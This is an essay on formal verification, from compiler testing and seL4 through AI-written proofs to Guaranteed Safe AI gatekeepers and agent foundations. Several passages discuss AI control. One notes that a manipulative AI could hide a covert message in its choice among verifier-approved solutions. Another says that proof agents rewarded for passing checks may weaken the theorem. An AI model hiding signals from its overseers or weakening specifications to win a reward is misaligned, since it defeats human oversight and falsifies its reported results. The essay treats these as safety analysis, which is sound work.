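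Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested it unusually well in 2011. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they could find bugs without knowing the correct output in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers.

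Some of those bugs were in CompCert. Several were in its front end, the part that reads the source code, which Leroy had not yet verified. Others came from its model of the processor. For example, one instruction moves an address by a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768. The model left out that limit, so CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The testers used six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified middle stages, although they had found such errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tried.

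This is some of the best evidence for formal verification, because outsiders with a reason to find fault tested verified and unverified code the same way. Their results also fit Leroy's theorem closely, since the bugs they found in CompCert were outside what he had proved.

### Attacking a helicopter

seL4 and CompCert helped persuade DARPA, the American military's research agency, to pay for a programme called HACMS, which aimed to make vehicles much harder to hack. Fisher and her coauthors ran it, so theirs is not an independent account, but the design of the tests was strong. Professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle, with full access to its documents and source code. In the first round, before anyone had improved the software, they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

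Engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common memory errors. They proved, among other things, that the new software would discard any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and could not get in.

For the next test, the engineers ran ordinary, unverified Linux software for the camera on the same computer as the flight-critical code, used seL4 to keep the two apart, and gave the attackers full control of the Linux side from the start. Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers destroyed the camera software during a flight but could not break out of their partition or disturb the flying. The result was the same on a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two people.

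Six weeks without a break-in is weak evidence by itself. The before-and-after comparison is more persuasive, because a similar team given the same time had earlier broken into everything. The tests excluded physical attacks, assumed that the hardware was correct, and did not count radio jamming. Within those limits, seL4 also provided something close to a safety margin, because the helicopter would still fly even if its designer was completely wrong about the camera software.

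### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy looked for bugs in three research systems that coordinate several computers over a network, each system with a machine-checked proof. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers to users.

Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected each system to the network and the disk. For example, the proofs had assumed that this layer would read a saved file correctly, and it sometimes didn't. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools, one of which could report success for a program it had failed to verify. Fonseca and his colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, which programmers find the hardest part of such systems to get right.

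The three proved systems had sixteen bugs between them, but a list of trusted parts makes such bugs much easier to find because people know where to look. Fonseca's group recommended testing exactly those parts.

### What a regulator accepts

Aviation regulators have a written rule for when a proof is good enough, which standards bodies in cryptography seem never to have had. Testing can't show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, so regulators judge how developers produced it. Under the standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical software must test it against its detailed requirements. They must also measure coverage, showing that the tests exercised every decision in the code and that each condition within a decision could change the outcome by itself.

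DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in December 2011, allows formal analysis to replace some of this work. A developer can prove that the code meets its detailed requirements instead of testing it against them. The developer must then replace coverage with a different argument, including evidence that the requirements are complete and that the program has no unintended code. The method must use a precise notation and must never report that a property holds when it might not. The developer also has to justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer also needs evidence that the property survives compilation.

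DO-333 does not allow a proof to replace all testing. Developers still have to run the finished program on the real hardware, which is roughly what Fetzer's objection requires. The rule also drew on the experience of Airbus, which had already persuaded regulators to accept proofs in place of tests of individual routines for some of the A380's software.

An outsider can check most of these conditions, because they concern documents and tools that a developer must hand over. The hardest condition to check is that the requirements are complete. DO-333, like DO-178C, relies on human reviewers for that.

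### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the cost of proofs kept formal verification rare. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs suits AI models especially well because it doesn't matter if they make things up, since the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. In autumn 2025, standard AI models could write a program and a valid proof for 82% of the Dafny specifications in one large benchmark, but only 27% of those in Lean. Dafny automates much of the reasoning, while Lean requires the author to supply more of the reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since then.

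A year later, Anthropic and a company called Theorem applied the method to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz feeds software huge numbers of semi-random inputs through small test programs and watches for crashes. Claude turned those test programs into theorems. For 239 of them, it proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, and the work took a few weeks.

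The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The theorems about the 123 verified libraries apply only to the code that each test program reaches, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most phones and personal computers have ARM or x86 processors, so the compiled copy of a library on someone's laptop is a different program from the one in the theorem. Other teams have started to work on this problem. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what he believes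 is the first published proof to cover a whole Linux program of a common type on an x86 processor.

A program can also be wrong without crashing. A decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy most no-crash theorems, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers errors like this, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Ruling them out requires writing those rules down. OpenNET reports that Claude went beyond a no-crash proof for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method with a published standard, and proved that the code follows the standard.

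### Reading the specification

In November, Google DeepMind presented a proof about the encrypted messaging app Signal that covers more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved that the compiled code keeps messages secret and detects forgeries, under assumptions about the underlying ciphers. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 16 working years to read the proof but only about three weeks to read the trusted part.

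De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore right that nobody would read the proofs, but a checker has made reading them unnecessary. Their point about social processes now applies to the 26,000 lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says that people trust seL4 and CompCert partly because experts reviewed them and others built on them. Both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, far more than experts can review. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software verified.

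AI models can write specifications too, but much less reliably than proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect several studies of this. In one, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The checker accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another, an AI model had to formalise a deliberately wrong step, that if 3^x is 5 then 3^(x+2) is 51 (the right answer is 45). The model made x a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies the first condition, the false statement became provable. In tests, nearly all AI-written models of real software had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% for matching the code's behaviour.

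Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in experts being needed. But the incentive they describe is real. If an agent is rewarded when a proof goes through, the easiest way to get the reward may be to weaken the theorem, which a proof checker will not detect.

One defence is to have someone else settle the specification before the proving starts. Chaudhuri and colleagues accepted only proofs of specifications that people had approved. They also put two old Signal bugs back into the code to test whether their theorems would catch them. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), each bug violated one of the theorems. The same test would quickly expose the faulty sorting specification, because a program that returned an empty list would satisfy it. Two bugs are a small sample, though,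 and the proof excluded key generation and covered only one-to-one conversations.

Developers can also reuse something precise that already exists. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, which translated mathematics from one proof language into another, people wrote a single rule that generated the specification for each translation task. The company says this made the work 350 times faster than manual verification. The OSS-Fuzz proofs similarly relied on tests that programmers had already written. Neither approach helps when nobody has written down what the software should do.

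Outsiders can check much of this. When a company announced that it had formally verified SP1, its software for producing cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly, the Ethereum Foundation reviewed the code and listed what it proved and assumed. Lean makes such a review easier because anything accepted without proof must appear as an explicit axiom. The unproved assumptions included the consistency of the machine's memory, which the company had also listed as a limitation in its announcement.

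Deciding whether the listed properties are the right ones is harder. Keles thinks correctness becomes harder to define the closer software comes to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which no formula exists. Researchers who hope to verify AI systems acting in the physical world will have to write specifications for much more than a list of numbers.

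## Guaranteed Safe AI: graded levels, a government programme and a bet on a lock

Guaranteed Safe AI is a plan to extend formal verification from software to AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed that a powerful AI model should never act directly. A gatekeeper would check each of its outputs and let through only those it could show to be safe. The 17 coauthors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

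### A gatekeeper for insulin

Suppose an AI model chooses insulin doses for a patient whose blood sugar is 10 millimoles per litre. Its gatekeeper needs a safety specification, in this case that blood sugar must not fall below 4, and a world model that predicts what each output would do. This world model predicts that each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by between 1 and 3. A verifier then works out whether an output meets the specification in the world model. Two units could lower blood sugar by at most 6, to 4, so the verifier accepts that dose. Three units could lower it to 1, so the verifier rejects that dose, although many patients would be fine.

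The gatekeeper can check the dose without tracing how the AI model chose it, so the AI model can remain a black box. The range of 1 to 3 provides some margin for patients who respond unusually strongly. But exercise also lowers blood sugar, and if the world model leaves it out, a patient who goes for a run after an approved dose may still collapse.

Dalrymple and colleagues set demanding conditions. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They sketch eight applications, whose specifications vary a lot in precision. An AI model that translates a program into another language must produce a program that behaves the same way, and engineers know how to state that requirement formally. An AI model that manages the climate must "ensure the stability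 of the climate system", a goal too vague to be a specification.

### Did a quarter of bridges collapse?

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what a theory of safety can do. They write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory then cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The modern figure matches its source, a 2014 dissertation by Wesley Cook, which estimated that between 87 and 222 American bridges collapse each year. The United States has about 600,000 bridges, so the higher estimate means that about 0.37% of them collapse per decade.

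The older figure is doubtful. It comes from David McCullough's popular history of the Brooklyn Bridge, and people usually quote it as about forty American bridges falling each year in the 1870s, or one for every four built. If both numbers were right, Americans built only about 160 bridges a year in a decade when they laid some 40,000 miles of railway. That is one bridge for every 25 miles of new track, even if none were built for roads. Forty collapses a year may well be right, but the one-in-four ratio probably applies to some narrower class of bridge, if it is right at all.

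Theory was only part of the reason bridges became much safer. In 1847, Squire Whipple published a correct way to calculate the forces in a truss bridge, yet in 1876 the truss bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under a train and killed about 90 people. Failures became rare after such calculations, better steel and inspections became routine.

### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of the gatekeeper on its own scale.

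| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges evaluate safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI model | A standard set of tests |
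| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of basic physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
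| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a bound on how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

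*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The text gives no minimum level for world models or specifications, but the approaches on each scale are coloured green if they qualify, yellow if they might and red if they don't. The threshold for verifiers isn't firm either, since *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British government programme, counts level 7 as enough. A verifier at that level would find every failure if it ran forever, but a week's run wouldn't show how many were left.

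The levels rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked, so they measure the strength of a guarantee rather than the maturity of a theory. A specification of everything humans might want is at the top of the specification scale, but nobody knows how to begin writing it. Level 3 specifications, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region, are routine in control engineering. They would rank higher on NASA's readiness levels, which record what engineers have demonstrated.

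The scales also lack a rule for grading a whole system. A gatekeeper with a level 10 verifier and a level 1 world model, for example, would produce short, readable proofs about a simulator that nobody understands. NASA's rule of grading a system by its least mature part would be hard to apply here, because level 5 on the world model scale doesn't correspond to level 5 on the verifier scale.

### A million steps

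A guarantee proved in a world model is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the verifier proves that a system meets an n-step specification in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the real system will meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong prediction, the proof guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe over a million steps (0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37). At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. The real chance of staying safe could be much higher, since a wrong prediction often does no harm.

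Raising the guarantee to 99% would require an error chance of about one in 100 million per step. To be 99% confident in a world model that accurate, a tester would have to see about 460 million steps without an error, which takes almost 15 years at one step per second. A flight controller that takes ten steps a second and must fail less than once in a billion hours needs a world model with an error chance below about 3 in 100 trillion per step. Testing the world model to that standard takes 525,000 years, exactly as long as testing the controller itself, so the proof does not reduce the amount of testing needed.

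That can still be progress. Many controllers can share one world model, and scientists have tested some parts of it, such as the laws of motion, for centuries. Engineers can also widen the model's ranges until errors become rare, though this means refusing more safe actions.

But the formula can also overstate safety in two ways. First, it assumes that the chance of an error is at most ε at every step, whatever happened before. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, every run could contain exactly one error, and the guarantee would drop from 37% to zero. Second, the chance of an error depends on how the actions are chosen. A search for the most profitable plan that passes the verifier will tend to find plans that look safe only because the world model is wrong about them. A test on ordinary plans would miss this, much as random messages would not have exposed the flaw in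 SSH.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying shorter periods, monitoring the system as it runs, and switching to a trusted backup if the world model's predictions start to fail. With the same ε, the guarantee for a period of 1,000 steps is 99.9%. Over a thousand such periods in a row, it falls back to 37% unless the monitor catches the errors in time. Much of the safety then comes from the monitor and the backup.

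### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has tried to put these ideas into practice through a programme first led by Dalrymple. He published the original plan in February 2024, organising it around three doubts and a demonstration to answer each one.

- Critics said nobody could formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world. The tools team would build software with which experts who are not mathematicians could model systems such as power grids and epidemics and write specifications for them. It would also build a proof checker for AI models to use.
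- Critics said AI systems with safety proofs couldn't compete with the rest. The machine-learning team would train a controller for some complex system, in simulation, with proved limits on its chance of failure. It had to beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience.
- Critics said nobody would use such systems. The applications teams would get an organisation to run one in production.

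By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped this would create a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was a practical route to superhuman AI. Countries might then agree to use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers. In his simple game-theory model, people currently expected this route to take 30 years and earn 3% as much profit as unconstrained AI. A successful programme would shift those expectations to 13 years and 6%, enough to make cooperation rational.

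An outsider could have checked the machine-learning and production demonstrations fairly easily, because whether a controller beats the alternatives can be measured. Under the plan, the benchmarks were to be set by the applications teams, who would not have trained the controller. The consensus would have been much harder to check, because the plan didn't specify whose agreement would count.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped its search for a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he already expected to reject every applicant. Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected, and he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA would expand the tools instead. His leading idea for a new demonstration was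 a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control that now send data over the open internet.

He was right about how quickly AI would learn to write proofs. Within a year, general-purpose AI models were proving properties of widely used software. But the cancelled demonstration would also have tested whether a controller with a safety proof can outperform one without such a proof, and faster proof-writing does not answer that question.

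Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, rewrote its plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools, and she makes cybersecurity the first application. She also writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

Her plan does not report any of the 2024 demonstrations as achieved. The tools are still being built, and their scope has widened. The plan drops the machine-learning demonstration. The applications teams are now to deliver several kinds of verified products instead of a safeguarded AI system running in production. They will start with software and move on to physical systems as the tools mature. The plan also replaces the hoped-for consensus with the more modest goal of producing evidence that changes what experts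 believe is achievable.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, so the tools and applications may still succeed. But success now means producing "credible proof points", and Ammann intends to keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves. That is sensible for a funder when the technology is changing this fast, though it means outsiders will have no fixed target to compare the results with in 2027.

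### A lock that nobody can pick

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, coauthors of the framework, had set out smaller challenges in 2023. They wanted "provably compliant" systems, with proofs that extend from the software down to the physics of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues repeat several of their examples, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time. The quadcopter from DARPA's HACMS programme already came close to the first, at least in software.

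In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another coauthor, published a list of 14 further projects. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it.

Most door locks contain a row of spring-loaded pins, and the right key lifts every pin to the correct height. Small manufacturing errors make one pin jam before the others, so a picker can feel when it reaches the right height and move on to the next. Five pins with ten possible heights allow 100,000 keys, but a picker who can solve one pin at a time needs at most 50 tries. The attack on SIKE worked in much the same way. Omohundro's idea was to separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing a picker can touch reveals the correct heights.

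Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic who had declined to be a coauthor of the 2024 paper, offered to bet that nobody would attempt the lock, or that it would fail. Goldhaber accepted, and put up $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified a design for a mechanical lock, the proof covers mechanical picking, and at least three consistent copies exist.
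- If that happens, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
- If there are no credible attempts, or it is unclear whether anyone really produced the lock, each gives half his stake to charity.

The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the pickers must be able to study it in advance. The arbiter is Raymond Arnold of LessWrong, the online forum where the bet was made. He said he would probably defer to a majority vote of the team that runs the forum.

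The bet is a better checkable milestone than any in ARIA's plans because it has fixed dates, an outside judge and testers who want the lock to fail. Its weak point is that "pick" was not defined in advance. One reader suggested defining it, but another replied that finding the right definition was a large part of the problem, so they left it to the arbiter.

At those stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if he has a 1 in 11 chance of winning (about 9%). He later put his chance below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. With less than four weeks until the first deadline, there is no sign of a formally verified mechanical lock. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covered the defeat of a lock billed as unpickable, but nothing suggests that the lock came with a proof. Readers debated in the comments whether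 an unpickable lock is possible, since operating any lock must change something inside that a good enough instrument could detect. One replied that it is possible if you limit the picker's effort. Cryptographers made the same choice in the 1980s, when they defined security against attackers with realistic computing power.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to make such a lock, the result will be weak evidence that modelling physical things is the hard part, since nobody produced a lock even though AI made software proofs much easier over the same two years. It will not show that such a lock is impossible.

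### Can anyone write the world model?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but he doubts that anyone can write a useful world model or specification for the cases that matter. He asks what they would look like for a biology lab, where the gatekeeper would have to stop dangerous experiments without stopping valuable research into dangerous things. Andrew Dickson made a similar argument about DNA synthesisers. He thinks predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body molecule by molecule, so nobody should expect a synthesiser with a proof of safety.

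Ammann published a reply to both critics before she took over ARIA's programme. She argued that a world model must be sound but needn't be complete. Everything it predicts must be true, but it can leave a lot open, as the insulin model does when it gives a range. For viruses, she would check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. She accepts that the test would also block some useful gene therapies.

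Her answer deals with Dickson's point about simulating a whole body, but it covers only viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the synthesiser to refuse sequences that could help make toxins, which can kill without infecting anyone. Ammann's other main example, a table-tennis robot that learned in simulation, is weaker. The simulation approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people. But as she says, nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the robot shows that a rough model can be useful, not that a sound one is feasible.

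Hatfield-Dodds also complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann largely concedes the limits. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify, and she recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems. Many narrow gatekeepers could still together provide a lot of protection.

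However, she also wrote that the approach is meant for AI models capable enough to manipulate the people who talk to them. When another critic asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, her answer was to restrict what the AI model can communicate. If 1,024 different solutions would pass the verifier, the AI model can hide a ten-bit message in its choice among them. If the verifier also requires a proof that the solution is the only correct one, the AI model can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This should work where it applies, but the same critic asked how much economically valuable work has a single provably correct answer, and probably not much does.

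Critics and supporters also disagree about proofs for neural networks. One way to prove limits on a network's output is to track the range of values that each step could produce, but this can overestimate the range. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x separately gives a range from −1 to 1. In a network with hundreds of billions of weights, such errors compound until the range is too wide to guarantee anything. Omohundro replied that there are much better methods, and that large networks need no such proof anyway, because the AI model can write a small program for the task and prove that the program is safe. A critic thought this approach would be hopelessly uncompetitive if it applied to every dangerous use of AI. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning demonstration would have provided some evidence on that question.

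The supporters have the better argument on monitoring. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring AI systems as they run, but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Every guarantee rests on assumptions, and something has to check that they still hold. For example, Chernobyl's reactor was stable on the assumption that it ran at full power, but no hardware kept it there.

### Wei Dai's argument from cryptography

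Wei Dai fears that researchers will prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that it used the wrong definition of safety. He says both mistakes still happen in cryptography after decades of work on concepts that seem much simpler. He doesn't expect AI researchers to have as long to get their definitions right. He adds that his own experience in cryptography dates from more than ten years ago.

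The history of cryptography supports him. Researchers first defined secrecy in 1982 but took until about 2001 to agree on a definition that also covered an attacker who tampers.

His two fears now deserve different weights. Machine checking would have exposed the gap in OAEP's proof, and AI has made such checking much easier. Checking would not have helped with SSH, where the proof was correct but the model was incomplete. Definitions are also harder to get right for AI. Dai imagines a hostile AI using a convincing but false argument to persuade someone in an impregnable fortress to give up their own goals, and asks whether that person's property is still secure. Whoever writes a specification of "secure property" would have to decide, since no proof checker can settle the question.

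Omohundro replied that the urgent task is the more modest one of giving voting systems, banks and communications rules that hold up against AI-driven attacks, and that society can settle the philosophy later. Dai answered that such modest aims leave out many dangers, including AI-made bioweapons, so the plan can't replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro said he would welcome a pause if one were possible, but he expected it to be short and thought people should spend it building these foundations.

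### A theorem about gatekeepers

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a much narrower result than the similar-sounding claim that gatekeepers can't work. A proof of that broader claim would settle much of this question.

He considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which ones may run. The programs may use any computation and run for any length of time, but they must never "open the safe". He proved that no system of checkable certificates can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved the conjecture. For every sound system of certificates, there is also a safe program, about as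 long as the system's verifier, that the system cannot certify. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe only if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so a sound system cannot contain one, and the program never opens the safe.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation until time is up. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that on every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and make any early verdict wrong by doing the opposite.

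These results don't rule out Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a verifier to accept everything safe, and the insulin gatekeeper refuses some doses that would do no harm. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. If it admits only programs that come with a valid proof, it will refuse some safe ones but never admit an unsafe one. Such cases seem to be rare unless someone writes programs to cause trouble. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program he could identify.

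The theorem is a bigger problem for duties than for prohibitions. If a program has a duty to eventually answer every request, no system of certificates can identify all the programs that comply, or all those that don't. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing rules about something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

In all of this, the forbidden act is a single event that everyone can recognise. Someone must first decide which events count as harm and predict which outputs would cause them, and the critics' main objections are about these steps.

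## Agent foundations: solving the problem first with unlimited computing power

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model or specification for the real world. Researchers in agent foundations think there is a more basic problem, which is that nobody could yet design a safe, powerful AI system even with a computer of unlimited speed and memory. They therefore study idealised versions of agents (systems that choose actions to achieve goals) before asking what a real computer could run.

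The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed this programme and called its goal "highly reliable agent designs". According to Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda*, MIRI wanted technical results that would show clear progress, such as a formal solution to a problem that nobody could yet solve even with unlimited computing power. MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024, but others have continued the work.

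### A cannonball in orbit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, explained the idea in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue MIRI published in 2018. It takes place in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the nose at it and steering along the way. Beth's institute is instead trying to work out how to fire a cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, so that it circles the planet without ever landing. Anyone who could plot a course to the Moon could solve this easily, so Beth is alarmed that nobody can, even though nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon.

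Newton's laws give the answer in a few lines. A falling object drops 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore never gets closer to the ground.

Beth also has a rule for when to take an idea seriously. If someone can reason rigorously that a rocket should definitely work in principle, she gives it perhaps an 85% chance of working in practice under the best conditions. She gives anything less rigorous a chance of roughly zero. Her rule makes a solution in principle necessary but not sufficient. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newtonian mechanics would have left many other problems to solve on the way to the Moon.

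The dialogue illustrates Yudkowsky's view of AI but is not evidence for it, because he chose a world in which Beth is right. The dialogue also makes her answer look easy to judge, because readers can check the cannonball's speed with Newton's laws. Astronomers have tested those laws on the planets for centuries, while nobody has a comparably tested theory for AI.

### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a famous chess-playing machine had a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess player has to choose.

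In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play chess perfectly. It would list every possible continuation to the end of the game and mark each final position as a win, a loss or a draw. It would then work backwards, assuming that both players always pick their best move. No computer could finish this calculation, because there are about 10^120 possible games by Shannon's estimate. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

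*Unbounded analysis*, an article on this method, concludes that people are still confused about a problem if they can't state a program that would solve it with unlimited computing power. They can test themselves by asking whether they could write the code without leaving anything undefined.

At least one group has treated a solution in principle as a sign of readiness. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a post for MIRI's summer fundraiser, Nate Soares reports that DeepMind's founders named four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. One was Shane Legg's completed thesis, which helped show how an agent could in principle solve any reinforcement learning problem, where the agent learns to earn a numerical reward. The founders were deciding whether to start building, so a mistake would mainly have wasted their time and money. Deciding that a finished system is safe to run requires much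 stronger evidence.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, proposed an idealized problem for alignment, similar to the cannonball problem for Moon landings. The task is to write a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it is far easier to define than human values. A carbon atom counts if it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the program's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state. This definition is slightly loose because it also counts the central atom of neopentane, a flammable gas, but diamond would score far better because nearly all its atoms qualify.

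Soares explained why nobody could write this program even for a computer the size of Jupiter. Researchers know a brute-force way to get a high score from a sealed box. The program treats every possible short program as a theory of how the box works, discards those that contradict its observations, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Then it takes whichever actions the remaining theories predict will score best. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, works like this. It never needs to examine the contents of its theories, because each one predicts the score directly.

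But the program gets no direct measurement of how much diamond the universe contains, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own theory of the world. Suppose its first theory describes atoms, and a later, more accurate one describes only protons, neutrons and electrons. The programmer could add a rule that a nucleus with six protons is carbon. But the next theory might contain only quantum fields, and nobody can write a translation in advance for a theory that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky calls this problem ontology identification. The program also has to represent its own computer as part of the world. AIXI can't represent the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own hardware, because its mathematics puts the agent outside the world it acts on.

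Soares distinguished problems people can solve in principle but not yet in practice from problems they can't solve even in principle. He put most AI research in the first group, because it concerns tasks whose results can be scored. Progress since then fits his division fairly well. Companies train AI models largely by scoring their output. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI safety* that by May the models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours. The diamond problem, by contrast, still has no accepted solution.

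Some readers thought the problem was a distraction. Jacob Cannell objected that assuming unlimited computing power can make the right method harder to find. For example, a good program for simulating a huge world computes only the parts that somebody will look at, but a researcher with unlimited computing power has no reason to think of that. He expected progress to come from approximations that engineers compare by experiment. Soares answered that the builders of early expert systems could have defended their special rules the same way, before Judea Pearl and others found a general way to reason with probabilities. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, while neural networks were replacing them almost everywhere. In the decade since, people have built AI more as Cannell expected, but it is still unclear whether they can make it safe without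 the missing theory.

### Marking the answer

Shannon's solution to chess is easy to check. The rules are exact, so perfect play can be defined, and a short proof shows that working backwards from the end of the game achieves it. A sceptic can also run the same program on noughts and crosses.

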